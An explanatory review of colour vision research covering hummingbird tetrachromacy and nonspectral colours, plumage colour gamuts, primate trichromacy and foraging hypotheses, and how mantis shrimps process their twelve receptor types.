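A bird can detect ultraviolet light without seeing it as a colour. Owls have lost the working gene for the fourth cone, yet scops owl parents changed how they shared out food at night when researchers altered the ultraviolet reflectance of the skin above their nestlings' beaks. Zueva and colleagues think the owls probably detect the ultraviolet with their rods, the receptors for dim light, in which case they see it only as extra brightness.

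### The colour tetrahedron

Researchers plot a colour in a bird's receptor space by calculating how much light each of the four cone types absorbs from it, relative to the background, and dividing each result by the sum of all four. The four shares add up to 1, so three dimensions are enough to plot them, and every colour falls within a tetrahedron. Each corner represents light that excites only one cone type. A colour with a share of 0.25 for each cone type lies at the centre and is white, grey or black to the bird. A colour that excites only the ultraviolet and red cones, and both equally, lies halfway along the edge between those two corners.

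Suppose one feather has shares of 0.4 for the ultraviolet cone and 0.2 for each of the others, and a second has 0.1 for the ultraviolet cone and 0.3 for each of the others. Without the ultraviolet cone, the other three have equal shares of a third for both feathers, so a trichromat with only those three cones would see both as grey. For the bird, the feathers lie on opposite sides of the tetrahedron's centre. More generally, every straight line from the ultraviolet corner through the tetrahedron becomes a single point for the trichromat. Human cones differ in sensitivity from a bird's, so people do not see exactly this reduced version, but they also lose a dimension.

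The fourth cone also adds colours that no single wavelength can produce. As the wavelength of a pure light increases, its position in the tetrahedral colour space moves roughly from the ultraviolet corner to blue, green and then red, along three of the six edges. The other three edges join cones that are not neighbours in the spectrum. *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors* (Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues, 2020) defines a colour as nonspectral if it mainly excites cones that are not neighbours. People have one such colour, purple, and birds should have five. Ultraviolet+red, ultraviolet+green and purple (blue and red) each involve two cones, while ultraviolet+yellow (ultraviolet, green and red) and ultraviolet+purple (ultraviolet, blue and red) involve three.

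### Hummingbirds at coloured feeders

The tetrahedron represents the colours a bird's receptors could allow it to distinguish. Stoddard and colleagues tested whether wild birds make these distinctions, using broad-tailed hummingbirds at about 2,900 metres in the Colorado mountains each summer from 2016 to 2018. They built two tubes, each holding four light-emitting diodes with peaks at 365, 457, 525 and 623 nanometres. By adjusting the four intensities, they could produce colours in much of the tetrahedron.

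The tubes stood on tripods about a metre apart, each beside a saucer. The saucer beside one colour held sugar solution, and the other held plain water. An observer ten metres away recorded which tube each arriving bird visited first. After every 25 visits, or every 15 minutes in the last year, the researchers swapped the two feeders so that the birds could not find the sugar by location. They also matched the two colours so that both should stimulate the double cones equally, except in three experiments where the double cones responded too weakly to ultraviolet.

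The birds made more than 6,000 visits across 19 experiments. Thirteen experiments tested nonspectral colours: five used ultraviolet+red, five ultraviolet+green, two purple and one ultraviolet+yellow. Some paired a mixture with one of its components, such as ultraviolet+red with plain red. Others paired two mixtures of the same components in different proportions. In one of these, the rewarded light was 75 per cent ultraviolet and 22 per cent red, and the unrewarded light was 23 per cent ultraviolet and 71 per cent red.

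Because new birds kept arriving and most were unmarked, Stoddard and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often a bird that had learned the task chose the rewarded colour. The estimate averaged 0.83 for nonspectral pairs, with every pair above 0.71, and 0.79 for red against green. The birds therefore distinguished colours that people cannot see about as well as they distinguished red from green. When both tubes showed the same light, the estimate was 0.58. Chance is 0.5, but the model does not allow lower values, so random variation can only raise the estimate. This result makes it unlikely that the birds found the sugar by smell or by following one another.

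The birds most likely compared their ultraviolet and green cones, which are not neighbours in the spectrum, rather than relying on a single cone type. They distinguished a mixture of 33 per cent ultraviolet and 44 per cent green from a mixture of 59 per cent ultraviolet and 27 per cent green. The two mixtures should excite the green cone about equally, so the birds could not have separated them with that cone alone. The ultraviolet cone could separate them, but earlier work suggests that this species does not distinguish ultraviolet lights by their intensity.

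The experiment does not prove that hummingbirds are tetrachromats, because an animal with only an ultraviolet and a red receptor could pass the ultraviolet+red tests. Direct proof would require showing that it takes four pure lights to match every colour the animal sees. Researchers have shown this in goldfish but have rarely tested it in birds. One genetic analysis did not find the gene for the fourth cone's opsin in the genome of Anna's hummingbird, though other researchers had sequenced it in three tropical hummingbird species. If the gene is missing in the broad-tailed hummingbird too, some other receptor must supply its sensitivity to ultraviolet.

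Distance in the tetrahedron is also an imperfect guide to similarity. Along the ultraviolet+green edge, the birds did better when the two colours were further apart, but along the ultraviolet+red edge there was no clear trend. The choices don't show whether a hummingbird sees ultraviolet+green as a blend of two colours or as one new colour.

Stoddard and colleagues used 965 measurements of plumage and 2,350 of plants to work out how common nonspectral colours are. They estimated that about 30 per cent of the plumage colours and 35 per cent of the plant colours are nonspectral to a hummingbird, compared with 7 and 19 per cent to a person.

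### The colours that feathers reach

Plumage has only some of the colours that birds can see. An earlier survey by Stoddard and Richard Prum plotted the same 965 plumage measurements, from 111 species, in the tetrahedron. The measurements enclosed 26 per cent of its volume for violet-sensitive eyes and 30 per cent for ultraviolet-sensitive ones. *Hummingbird plumage color diversity exceeds the known gamut of all other birds* (Venable, Gahm and Prum, 2022) reports measurements of more than 1,600 plumage patches from 114 hummingbird species. For violet-sensitive eyes, hummingbirds alone fill 34.2 per cent of the tetrahedron, and adding them to the earlier survey raises the total for birds to 40.5 per cent.

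The gain comes from stacks of tiny pigment granules in the feather's finest branches, which reflect some wavelengths strongly by interference. One stack can reflect at two or three separate wavelengths, and peaks that are far apart excite cones that are not adjacent in the spectrum. This is how hummingbirds produce purples and combinations of green with ultraviolet that the earlier survey had barely found. Stoddard and Prum had suggested that these regions of colour space were empty because the colours are hard to make, rather than because they would be poor signals, and the hummingbirds support that explanation.

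The comparison somewhat favours hummingbirds. An enclosed volume can only grow as measurements are added, and Venable and colleagues took at least 18 per bird without averaging them, compared with 6 to 13 in the earlier survey. Volume also doesn't measure how the colours are spread inside it. Krishnan, Singh and Tamma (2020), in *Visual signal evolution along complementary color axes in four bird lineages*, found that in pittas, barbets, parakeets and sandgrouse, a single line through the three-dimensional colour space accounts for 70 to 85 per cent of the variation in plumage colour.

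### Sexes that look alike to people

In many songbird species, males and females look the same to people. Muir Eaton used the receptor-noise-limited model in 2005 to calculate that in 92.8 per cent of 139 such species, birds could see a difference between the sexes in at least one patch of plumage. Kevin Burns and Allison Shultz later calculated that birds could see a difference in 97.3 per cent of 376 species of tanagers and cardinals, though people had classed only half of the 376 as differing in colour.

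These figures depend heavily on the threshold. Both use a distance of 1, which animals reach only under very good conditions. *Light matters*, a study of birds in the Amazon basin, found a visible difference in 81.8 per cent of its species at a threshold of 1 but in only about 27 per cent at a threshold of 2. In *Pressure for rapid and accurate mate recognition promotes avian‐perceived plumage sexual dichromatism*, which counts differences in brightness as well as colour, the sexes look alike in 1 of 77 thrush species at a threshold of 1, in 34 at 2 and in 49 at 3. Measuring more patches also raises the number of species counted as differing, because a single patch above the threshold is enough.

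Benítez Saldívar and Massoni (2018), in *Lack of conspecific visual discrimination between second-year males and females*, show how ordinary variation can be mistaken for a difference between the sexes. They studied the saffron finch in Argentina, where older males are golden yellow but second-year males look like the dull females to people. Second-year males and females both have a yellow patch under the wing. The colour of this patch differed by 1.74 on average between a young male and a female, which is above the lower threshold, but by 1.88 between two females. The typical colours of the two groups differed by only 0.54, which was statistically significant but probably too small for the birds to see. The researchers ran no behavioural test, and the birds may not need the colour to tell the sexes apart, since only males sing.

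Birds can also fail to respond to differences that the model predicts they can see. Lind (2016), in *Colour vision and background adaptation in a passerine bird, the zebra finch*, trained female zebra finches to choose a red disc over a less saturated one on a computer screen. The model adjusts both discs equally for the background, and this adjustment cancels out when one subtracts the logarithms, so the predicted distance is the same on every background. But the birds' thresholds were about five times higher on a green background than on a reddish one. Two of the five birds never did better than chance on green, even when the discs were 6.9 thresholds apart. Red feathers seen against leaves may therefore look more alike to a bird than the model predicts.

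### The blue tit's crown

The blue tit's crown looks blue to people but also reflects ultraviolet, and many researchers have asked whether the birds use the ultraviolet to choose mates. *Female attractiveness affects paternal investment* reports that the ultraviolet of partners' crowns was strongly correlated across 19 pairs (r = 0.73). It also describes an experiment in which the ultraviolet in 19 females' crowns was reduced by about 13 per cent on average, with 11 other females as controls, and reports that males adjusted their investment in the young to the female's attractiveness.

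Larger samples give less consistent results. Fargevieille, Grégoire and colleagues (2017), in *Assortative mating by colored ornaments in blue tits*, followed 1,657 pairs in four populations over ten years. In some years birds with similar crowns tended to pair up, and in others the tendency reversed. Overall the correlation was moderately positive, but it differed between populations, including two neighbouring ones. Even a steady correlation would not prove that the birds choose mates by colour, because brighter birds might breed earlier or hold better territories and so meet one another more often.

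The evidence on parental care is also mixed. *Structural (UV) and carotenoid‐based plumage coloration* reports that a bird's ultraviolet crown did not predict how much it invested in its young, and endorses a review by Timothy Parker that judged most earlier findings on the crown uncertain. Blue tits have receptors for ultraviolet, and the experiment with dulled females suggests that it can matter to them, but how much it usually influences their choice of mate is unresolved.

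### Jackdaws and human colours

Bird and human colour vision are more alike when ultraviolet plays little part. Lind points out that human thresholds also rise when the colours being compared differ strongly from their background. In *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance*, Lingstädt, Apostel and Rose (2025) trained two jackdaws to peck a screen if two squares differed in colour and to wait if they matched. The colours came from a circle of 64 hues, and one bird made five sixths of the 24,426 comparisons.

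The jackdaws did best with oranges, cyans and purples and worst with greens and blues. The researchers had spaced the hues evenly in the computer's colour code, but many of the greens and blues had nearly the same dominant wavelength, the single wavelength of light that matches a colour's hue for a standard human observer. Dominant wavelength predicted the birds' errors better than brightness or saturation did. Lingstädt and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which jackdaws remembering colours showed biases towards categories similar to those of primates.

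Part of this agreement comes from the monitors, which mix three lights chosen for human eyes. Lind calculated that his monitor barely stimulated the zebra finch's ultraviolet cone. A bird looking at such a screen sees only a thin slice of its tetrahedral colour space, where its perception has little chance to differ from a person's.

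## Primates, the third cone, and the search for fruit and young leaves

Most placental mammals, such as deer, are dichromats, with only two of the four ancestral cone opsins. In primates, one responds best to light at about 410 to 430 nanometres and the other somewhere between 530 and 560. Some primates, including humans, are the only placental mammals with trichromatic vision. Kawamura (2016) explains in *Color vision diversity and significance in primates* that these primates evolved two versions of the longer-wave opsin, rather than regaining the opsins their ancestors had lost.

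The two versions of the protein differ by only a few mutations. Three amino acid positions account for most of the variation in its peak wavelength, which is about 560 nanometres in the longest-wave version. Swapping the amino acid at one of these positions shortens the peak wavelength by about 5, 10 or 17 nanometres, depending on the position, and swapping all three brings it to about 530.

Primate retinas already had the wiring for an opponent channel between the two versions of the longer-wave opsin. Midget ganglion cells, which give primates their sharp vision, compare the signal from one or a few longer-wave cones with the signals from surrounding cones. Once neighbouring cones contained different opsins, this comparison also produced a red–green signal.

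### One gene or two

The gene for the longer-wave opsin is on the X chromosome, of which males have one copy and females two. In an ancestor of the Old World monkeys, apes and humans, this gene duplicated, so each X chromosome now carries both versions. Both males and females are therefore trichromats, a condition called routine trichromacy. Howler monkeys, which live in Central and South America, acquired it through a separate duplication.

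Most other New World monkeys have a single longer-wave gene that comes in several versions, or alleles. A male has one allele and is always a dichromat. A female who inherits two different alleles is a trichromat, because each of her cells switches off one X chromosome at random, so some of her cones make one opsin and some the other. A female with two identical alleles is a dichromat. If females inherit their two alleles independently, the share of females who are trichromats is 1 − Σp², where each p is the frequency of one allele. With two equally common alleles, half the females are trichromats, and with three, two thirds are.

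White-faced capuchins have three alleles for longer-wave cone pigments, with peak sensitivities at 532, 543 and 561 nanometres, according to *Trichromatic perception of flower colour improves resource detection among New World monkeys* (2018). A single troop can therefore contain three kinds of dichromat and three kinds of trichromat, each with its own colour similarity space. The trichromats differ in how well they distinguish reds from greens, because the peaks of their two longer-wave cones can be 11, 18 or 29 nanometres apart.

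A troop with both dichromats and trichromats is a natural experiment, because its members look for the same food in the same trees. Comparisons between species cannot easily separate the effect of an extra cone from differences in diet, body size or habitat. *Color vision improves foraging success and accelerates reproduction in a jumping spider* notes that experiments that alter an animal's colour vision and measure the benefits are rare in any group of animals. All males in these troops are dichromats, so researchers must compare females with one another or allow for other differences between the sexes.

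### The fruit and young-leaf hypotheses

The idea that primate colour vision evolved together with fruit colours goes back to Grant Allen's *The Colour-Sense* (1879). The modern fruit hypothesis starts from the observation that forest leaves vary greatly in brightness, partly because of shadows, and along the blue–yellow axis, but little in the balance between the two longer-wave cones. A red or orange fruit may be as bright as some leaves and as yellow as others, but it stands out on the red–green axis, which only trichromats have. If the hypothesis is right, trichromats should find and eat such fruit faster than dichromats, especially from a distance, where a monkey sees many different leaves at once.

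The young-leaf hypothesis concerns what primates eat when fruit is scarce. Many tropical trees produce reddish young leaves, which are more nutritious than mature ones and have fewer chemical and mechanical defences. Primates that depend on these leaves should benefit from distinguishing them from green foliage. The hypothesis therefore predicts that leaf-eating lineages have routine trichromacy and that young leaves differ from mature ones mainly on the red–green axis. Melin, Khetpal and colleagues (2017) argue in *Howler monkey foraging ecology suggests convergent evolution of routine trichromacy* that the selection pressures behind routine trichromacy may differ from those that maintain a mixture of dichromats and trichromats, so the fruit and young-leaf hypotheses could both be partly right.

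### Fruit within reach

In captivity, trichromatic monkeys have an advantage when they search for reddish food. Bunce (2011) noted that definitive evidence of this advantage was still lacking for wild monkeys feeding within fruit trees. Hiramatsu, Melin and colleagues (2008) had looked for it in wild spider monkeys at Santa Rosa, Costa Rica, in *Importance of Achromatic Contrast in Short-Range Fruit Foraging of Primates*. They used opsin genes from the monkeys' droppings to identify 12 dichromats and 9 trichromats, then recorded 5,517 selections of fruit within a monkey's grasp. Dichromats and trichromats did not differ significantly in how many fruits they inspected per minute, how many they ate per minute, or what share of the inspected fruits they ate.

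Luminance contrast, the difference in brightness between a fruit and the leaves around it, was the best predictor of foraging efficiency. A made-up example shows why it can help both dichromats and trichromats. The spider monkeys' two longer-wave cones have peaks at 538 and 553 nanometres. Suppose a leaf excites both equally, and a dark red fig sends the 553 cone 60 per cent as much light as the leaf does and the 538 cone 50 per cent as much. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −0.51 and −0.69, and the difference between them, 0.18, is the red–green contrast. A trichromat adds the two signals to judge brightness, which gives a contrast of ln(0.55), or 0.60 ignoring the sign. A dichromat with only the 553 cone has a brightness contrast of 0.51, so it misses the red–green contrast but still sees the fig as much darker than the leaf. Three species of reddish fig made up 54 per cent of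 the monkeys' attempts, and these figs were relatively dark as well as red.

The experiment tests only part of the fruit hypothesis. Every fruit was 30 to 40 centimetres from the monkey, and both groups ate such a high proportion of the reddish figs they inspected that trichromats could hardly have done better. With 21 monkeys, a modest advantage could also have gone unnoticed.

*Trichromacy increases fruit intake rates of wild capuchins* (2017), a larger study also done at Santa Rosa, did find an advantage. It analysed 19,043 feeding events by 72 white-faced capuchins on 27 plant species. After the researchers controlled for plant species and the monkeys' age, trichromats ate conspicuously coloured fruit faster than dichromats did. The larger sample may explain why the result differs from the spider monkey one. In some capuchin trichromats, the peak sensitivities of the two longer-wave cones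 are also almost twice as far apart as in the spider monkeys, which makes red–green differences easier to see.

The advantage could be much larger from a distance. Kawamura describes a simulation in which trichromatic capuchins could distinguish about 70 to 80 per cent of the fruits in their diet from leaves, while dichromats could distinguish less than a third. But observers can't easily tell when a wild monkey first notices a distant fruit, and monkeys may remember where the fruit trees are. Two studies of wild tamarins, small New World monkeys, found no consistent sign that trichromats were better at leading their group to feeding trees or at locating feeding sites.

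Dichromats can also use other senses. Melin, Nevo and colleagues followed 75 capuchins for 25 months and found that the red–green colour-blind ones sniffed fruit more often (*Fruit scent and observer colour vision shape food-selection strategies*). *Anatomy and dietary specialization influence sensory behaviour among sympatric primates*, which compares howlers, spider monkeys and capuchins, reports that dichromats sniffed, bit and rejected fruit more often than trichromats, particularly when the fruit's colour blended with the leaves. The two groups accepted conspicuous fruit equally often. Dichromacy may therefore slow a monkey down somewhat without changing much of what it eats.

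### Howlers and young leaves

Howlers eat more leaves than any other New World monkeys, and they are the only ones known to have routine trichromacy. At Santa Rosa, Melin and colleagues measured the colours of young and mature leaves from eight plant species. Young leaves were clearly separate from mature leaves on the red–green axis in three species, but they were not clearly separate in brightness or on the blue–yellow axis in any species. The researchers then used a receptor-noise model to predict what a howler would see with three cone types and with two. Trichromats had a predicted advantage of more than one threshold for four of the species, including the fig *Ficus bullenoi*.

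The measured species accounted for 67 per cent of the time howlers spent eating young leaves, but figs alone accounted for 42 per cent. Observers who recorded the diet in the 1990s could not tell fig species apart, and the researchers later measured only *F. bullenoi*. Without figs, the species with a clear trichromat advantage made up only about 9 per cent of young-leaf feeding. The case for leaves therefore depends heavily on whether the other figs that howlers eat also have reddish young leaves. If they do, figs would be especially important, because they produce new leaves when few other trees do.

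Melin and colleagues also sequenced opsin genes from five male and three female howlers. Two of their eleven X chromosomes, or 18 per cent, carried a hybrid of the two longer-wave genes. Adding four chromosomes from earlier work in Nicaragua lowers the figure to 13 per cent, a rough estimate from a very small sample. The hybrid opsin peaks at 547 nanometres, between the howler's usual peaks of 532 and 564. A male with a hybrid gene is still a trichromat, but the peaks of his two longer-wave cones are closer together. The model predicted that such monkeys would find young leaves slightly less well than ordinary trichromats but much better than dichromats.

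Hybrid genes appear to be much rarer in Old World monkeys. Kawamura reports that only 3 of 744 male long-tailed macaques had a single hybrid gene, which made them dichromats. Researchers found no variants among 455 males of other macaque species, he also reports. Selection for the standard pair of opsins may therefore be weaker in howlers than in macaques.

All howlers have two longer-wave genes, so the dichromats in the leaf study were hypothetical, and the researchers could not link any howler's diet to its own genes. They also did not measure fruit, which makes up 25 to 50 per cent of one howler species' diet, according to *The effect of colour vision status*. Melin and colleagues favour the explanation that the gene duplication spread because it helped howlers find young leaves, but they cannot rule out that it spread by chance, or that the other New World monkeys never had a suitable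 duplication.

Howlers, capuchins and spider monkeys all live at Santa Rosa, so the forest itself does not explain the difference in their colour vision. If selection fitted their colour vision to their needs, it did so through what each species eats there. Howlers and Old World monkeys have almost the same cone peaks, but most variation in the longer-wave opsin comes from the same three positions, so only a few pairs of peaks could evolve. This makes the resemblance weaker evidence that their colour vision evolved for the same task.

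### Palm fruits on three continents

The fruit hypothesis also predicts that trichromatic species should be most numerous where many fruits are red, orange or yellow. Onstein, Vink and colleagues (2020), in *Palm fruit colours are linked to the broad-scale distribution and diversification*, tested this with 411 primate species and the fruit colours of 1,749 palm species. Palms are useful for this test because many animals rely on their fruit when other fruit is scarce. The researchers related the number of primate species in each region to the proportion of its palms with conspicuous fruit, allowing for climate, forest height and area.

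Worldwide, regions with a higher proportion of conspicuous palms had more species of fruit-eating, day-active routine trichromats. An increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of conspicuous palms went with an increase of 0.55 standard deviations in the (transformed) number of these species. For species that include both dichromats and trichromats, the corresponding increase was 0.17 standard deviations, no higher than expected by chance when the researchers reshuffled the primates among regions.

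When Onstein and colleagues analysed the continents separately, the relationship held only in Africa, with a coefficient of 0.29. In the Americas the coefficient was −0.58, but the routine trichromats there are howlers, which eat mostly leaves. Asia has 82 species of routine trichromats, more than Africa's 62, but shows no significant relationship, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The researchers suggest that Asian macaques eat palm fruits of many colours, and that birds and bats may have had more influence on fruit colour there. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

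The African result cannot explain why the third cone evolved. Routine trichromacy evolved about 20 to 30 million years ago, but African trichromats and conspicuous palms began to diversify rapidly only about 10 million years ago. Palm fruit may still have helped trichromats spread. The researchers state that their analyses do not prove causality, and they had no comparable data on leaf colours to test the young-leaf hypothesis against the fruit hypothesis.

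### Why the advantage is conditional

Kawamura concludes that the value of trichromacy is "conditional rather than universal". This is partly because dichromats do better at some tasks. They find more camouflaged insects than trichromats do among wild capuchins and among wild and captive tamarins, and dichromatic captive marmosets forage better in dim light. A patchwork of reds and greens can hide an insect's outline from a trichromat, but the patches look more alike to a dichromat, so the outline may be easier to see.

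These differences could maintain both types of vision if dichromats and trichromats specialised in different foods, but the evidence is mixed. *Diet variation driven by color vision phenotype in wild capuchin monkeys* (2021) reports that trichromatic females ate more conspicuous fruit and dichromatic females more camouflaged invertebrates when fruit was abundant, but not when it was scarce. *Does colour vision type drive dietary and nutritional niche differentiation*, which appears to come from the same project, confirms the result for invertebrates but finds that dichromats ate more dark reddish figs. Such figs probably contrast with leaves in brightness, as they did for the spider monkeys. *Testing the niche differentiation hypothesis in wild capuchin monkeys* used 21,984 observations of 48 females and found no significant difference in the time the two groups spent looking for each type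 of food, though they may still have caught different insects in that time.

It is also unclear whether better foraging leads to more offspring. Fedigan and colleagues, whose work Kawamura reviews, compared female capuchins using 26 years of records and found that trichromats had no advantage in fertility, survival or offspring survival. Yet genetic evidence indicates that selection maintains the different opsin alleles in capuchins and spider monkeys.

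Allele frequencies suggest that selection does not simply favour trichromats. If it did, the alleles should be about equally common, since that produces the most trichromats, but in several species the longest-wave allele is the most common. Among the 21 spider monkeys, it accounted for 24 of 38 gene copies. The longest-wave and shortest-wave alleles both help trichromats, but the longest-wave allele also gives dichromats their best blue–yellow vision, because it puts their two cone types furthest apart in wavelength, while the shortest-wave allele gives them the poorest.

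Some researchers have proposed that the third cone evolved for a social purpose, to detect changes in the colour of blood beneath bare skin. *Variation and heritability of retinal cone ratios in a free‐ranging population* instead describes trichromacy as first improving foraging and then allowing colourful sexual and social signals to evolve. The bald uakari, a New World monkey, has a bright red face even though the species lacks routine trichromacy. It has six alleles of the longer-wave gene, more than any other New World monkey in Kawamura's review, but its males are all dichromats and must judge one another's faces without a red–green signal.

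## Mantis shrimps and their twelve colour receptors

Mantis shrimps, or stomatopods, are marine predators that live mostly in shallow tropical water and separated from the other crustaceans about 400 million years ago. They have twelve types of colour receptor, yet they tell neighbouring wavelengths apart less well than people do. In monkeys, by contrast, one extra cone type lets trichromats distinguish reds from greens that their dichromatic relatives confuse. Biologists have spent more than a decade trying to explain why the mantis shrimp's many receptors give such coarse discrimination.

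### The midband and its scanning movements

The upper and lower hemispheres of a mantis shrimp's compound eye handle brightness and motion much as other crustaceans' eyes do. The midband, a strip between the hemispheres, has six rows of ommatidia, the small units of a compound eye, in most shallow-water species. Rows 5 and 6 detect polarised light, and rows 1 to 4 are specialised for colour.

Each ommatidium in the four colour rows has three tiers of receptor cells, and light passes through them in turn. The top tier responds to ultraviolet, the middle tier to shorter visible wavelengths and the bottom tier to longer ones (Cronin, Porter and colleagues, 2022, *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*). The sensitivities differ from row to row, so four rows of three tiers give twelve receptor types. They cover the spectrum from about 300 to 720 nanometres, four in the ultraviolet and eight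 in the range people see.

Each receptor type responds to a much narrower band of wavelengths than a human cone does. The upper tiers absorb some of the light before it reaches the lower ones, and rows 2 and 3 also contain coloured filters between the tiers. Filters can also create different receptor types without a different pigment for each. Bok, Porter and colleagues found in *Biological sunscreens tune polychromatic ultraviolet vision in mantis shrimp* that the ultraviolet receptors of *Neogonodactylus oerstedii*, a Caribbean species, use only two visual pigments, although the eye can contain up to six narrowly tuned ultraviolet types.

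The midband views only a narrow slice of the scene, so the animal slowly moves its eyes to sweep the midband across objects, collecting colour information piece by piece. *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* (Streets, England and Marshall, 2022) compares this to the scanning done by photocopiers, barcode readers and satellites.

Few biologists think mantis shrimps have an eleven-dimensional colour space, although twelve receptor types could in principle support one, with eleven opponent channels. Streets and colleagues cite calculations in which an opponent system needs only about four receptor types to extract nearly all the colour information in natural scenes, and they know of no natural task that would require twelve.

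### How far apart two wavelengths must be

Hanne Thoen and colleagues at the University of Queensland directly measured how well mantis shrimps tell colours apart and published the results in *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp* (2014). They used *Haptosquilla trispinosa*, a reef species about 2 to 3.5 centimetres long. In *The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite*, Yong (2014) reports that each animal faced two optical fibres showing different colours and got food if it attacked the right one. Thoen said in a University of Queensland statement that she began with colours as different as red and blue, then brought them closer together along the spectrum and noted when the animals started to make mistakes.

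The mantis shrimps needed a difference in wavelength of 15 to 25 nanometres, depending on the part of the spectrum. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system of stomatopod* (Wang and Marshall, 2025) gives ranges of 1 to 8 nanometres for people, 5 to 20 for honeybees, 3 to 20 for goldfish and from under 1 to 15 for a butterfly. These four species all behave as trichromats or tetrachromats.

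The ranges overlap, so a honeybee in the worst part of its spectrum tells colours apart no better than a mantis shrimp in the best part of its own. Laboratories also define thresholds differently. But the mantis shrimps did much worse than a model of their own receptors predicted. Tom Cronin, a specialist in mantis shrimp vision, told Yong that he found the data convincing but would have expected far better discrimination. He also wondered whether the animals combine their receptor signals differently when they judge a mate's display than when they look for food.

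### Reading off the strongest receptor

Thoen and colleagues concluded that mantis shrimps do not compare receptors in opponent channels. In *Evolution of neural computations* (2014), Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues describe the simplest alternative, in which the perceived colour is the preferred wavelength of whichever receptor responds most.

Suppose three neighbouring receptors peak at 500, 535 and 570 nanometres. Light A excites them to 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, light B to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, and light C to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.15. An opponent channel that subtracts the second response from the first gives −0.7 for A, −0.1 for B and 0.1 for C, so B is much more similar to C than to A. Under the strongest-receptor rule, A and B are identical because both excite the 535-nanometre receptor most, and C differs from them because its strongest response is at 500.

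If mantis shrimps followed this rule strictly, their colour similarity space would consist of twelve bins. Two lights would look the same if they fell in the same bin and different otherwise, regardless of how far apart their wavelengths were. Twelve equal bins between 300 and 720 nanometres would each be 35 nanometres wide.

Justin Marshall, who led the 2014 study, described a looser version to Yong, often called the barcode hypothesis. The eye might send the whole pattern of twelve responses to the brain, which would match it against a stored table of colours, much as software identifies land cover in satellite images. This explains the coarse thresholds less well than the strongest-receptor rule does, because a pattern of twelve graded responses contains enough information to separate very similar colours. To produce those thresholds, the brain would have to store few patterns or match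 them crudely.

Either method could save time and brain tissue, which might suit a small-brained predator that strikes very fast. Michael Bok, who was not involved in the 2014 study, suggested in Science News' *Mantis shrimp’s bizarre visual system may save brainpower* that the eye does most of the colour processing, which makes it faster but leaves the animal poor at telling colours apart. Yong calls the explanation conjecture, and Marshall told him that the team did not fully understand what the animals were doing.

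A post on cogsci.nl proposed testing whether mantis shrimps can tell a mixture of blue and yellow from green. To an animal with few opponent channels, the two may look identical, as some mixtures and pure lights do to honeybees. Under the strongest-receptor rule, the mixture would look blue or yellow, not green.

### Pale colours and long captivity

An experiment published in 1996 supported the barcode hypothesis. Peacock mantis shrimps learned to find food in coloured containers but could not tell a pale blue one from grey ones. A pale colour reflects some light at every wavelength, so it excites all the receptors in much the same pattern as grey. An animal that reads only the pattern, without comparing receptors, should have trouble with all pale colours.

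Streets and colleagues tested this prediction in *H. trispinosa* by training each animal to take one colour and ignore greys of varying brightness. They attached small filters to the heads of white cable ties, which the animals could pull into their burrows like prey. The colours were strong and pale versions of red, orange, green and blue. The animals learned to distinguish all eight from grey, but they did better with pale red and pale blue than with the strong versions, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicted.

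The researchers did not conclude that mantis shrimps use opponent channels, partly because the animals' performance declined in captivity. Animals tested on strong red, green and blue soon after capture chose correctly, but between the eleventh and twentieth weeks under artificial light they did no better than chance. Mantis shrimps can change their receptors' sensitivities to suit the available light, and they need carotenoids from their diet to make their red filters. The tested animals also took part in fewer trials over time, so some of the decline may reflect lost motivation. The peacock mantis shrimps in the 1996 study had come from a dealer after an unknown time in captivity and lived under fluorescent tubes, which may be why they failed with pale blue. Streets and colleagues recommend re-examining colour experiments on captive animals.

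### Finding colours under coloured light

Wang and Marshall designed a more direct test with freshly caught *H. trispinosa* on the Great Barrier Reef. They trained the animals in daylight to take a blue, green or red cable tie and leave two grey ones, then covered the tank with a filter of the trained colour. Under a red filter, hardly any light below 590 nanometres reaches the animal. The red tie and the grey ties then all reflect mainly red light, so they excite the same few receptors.

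An invented example shows what comparing receptors adds. Suppose that under red light a grey tie gives a response of 10 in the middle tier of row 3 and 20 in the bottom tier, while a red tie gives 4 and 18. The bottom tier responds most to both ties, so the strongest-receptor rule treats them as the same colour. But the natural logarithm of the bottom tier's response divided by the middle tier's is 0.69 for the grey tie and 1.50 for the red one. A grey tie half as bright gives 5 and 10, which also works out to 0.69. An animal that compares the tiers can therefore tell the red tie from grey ties of any brightness.

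Of 69 animals that began training, 20 performed reliably enough in daylight for the researchers to analyse their results. Chance was 33 per cent. The eight red-trained animals chose correctly in 74 per cent of trials under the red filter and 75 per cent in daylight. The eight green-trained animals were correct in 76 per cent under the green filter and 71 per cent in daylight. The four blue-trained animals were correct in 40 per cent under the blue filter, which was not reliably above chance, and 76 per cent in daylight.

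Wang and Marshall calculated how far apart the coloured and grey ties would lie if each row compared its middle and bottom tiers. Under blue light, the difference was small in all four rows, so the same model could account for both the successes and the failure. They also suggest the animals may avoid blue food because blue is a courtship signal in this species. The evidence for this is slight, because untrained animals in the 2022 study preferred grey to strong colours overall, but the preference was not significant for blue alone.

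The rows may also explain why the 2014 thresholds of Thoen's animals showed only four regions of better discrimination. These regions line up with the ranges of the four rows. A trichromat such as the honeybee usually has two regions of best discrimination, and a tetrachromat has three. Mantis shrimps have eight receptor types between 400 and 750 nanometres, and eight bins would have seven boundaries. The anatomy also fits this explanation, since the two tiers of a row send their axons to separate layers of the first visual centre. Other crustaceans use the same arrangement to compare light polarised in different directions, and mantis shrimps may have adapted it for colour.

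Together, these results favour a hybrid system in which each row probably compares its two tiers, and the brain identifies the broad region of the spectrum from which rows respond. Similarity would then vary smoothly within a row's range, but only coarsely across the whole spectrum. The strongest-receptor rule alone no longer fits well, unless the coloured and grey ties happened to fall in different bins. The barcode hypothesis is harder to reject, because an animal that recognises a pattern at any brightness must be comparing receptors in some way. Marshall is an author of the 2014, 2022 and 2025 studies, so this change of view came from the laboratory that proposed the new system.

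The 2025 experiment was small, and its main test treated every choice as independent even though the same animals made many of them. The experiment shows only what the animals can distinguish, so researchers still need recordings from the neurons that would make the comparisons. They do not know whether these comparisons extend across rows or include the ultraviolet tier.

### A possible parallel in the primate brain

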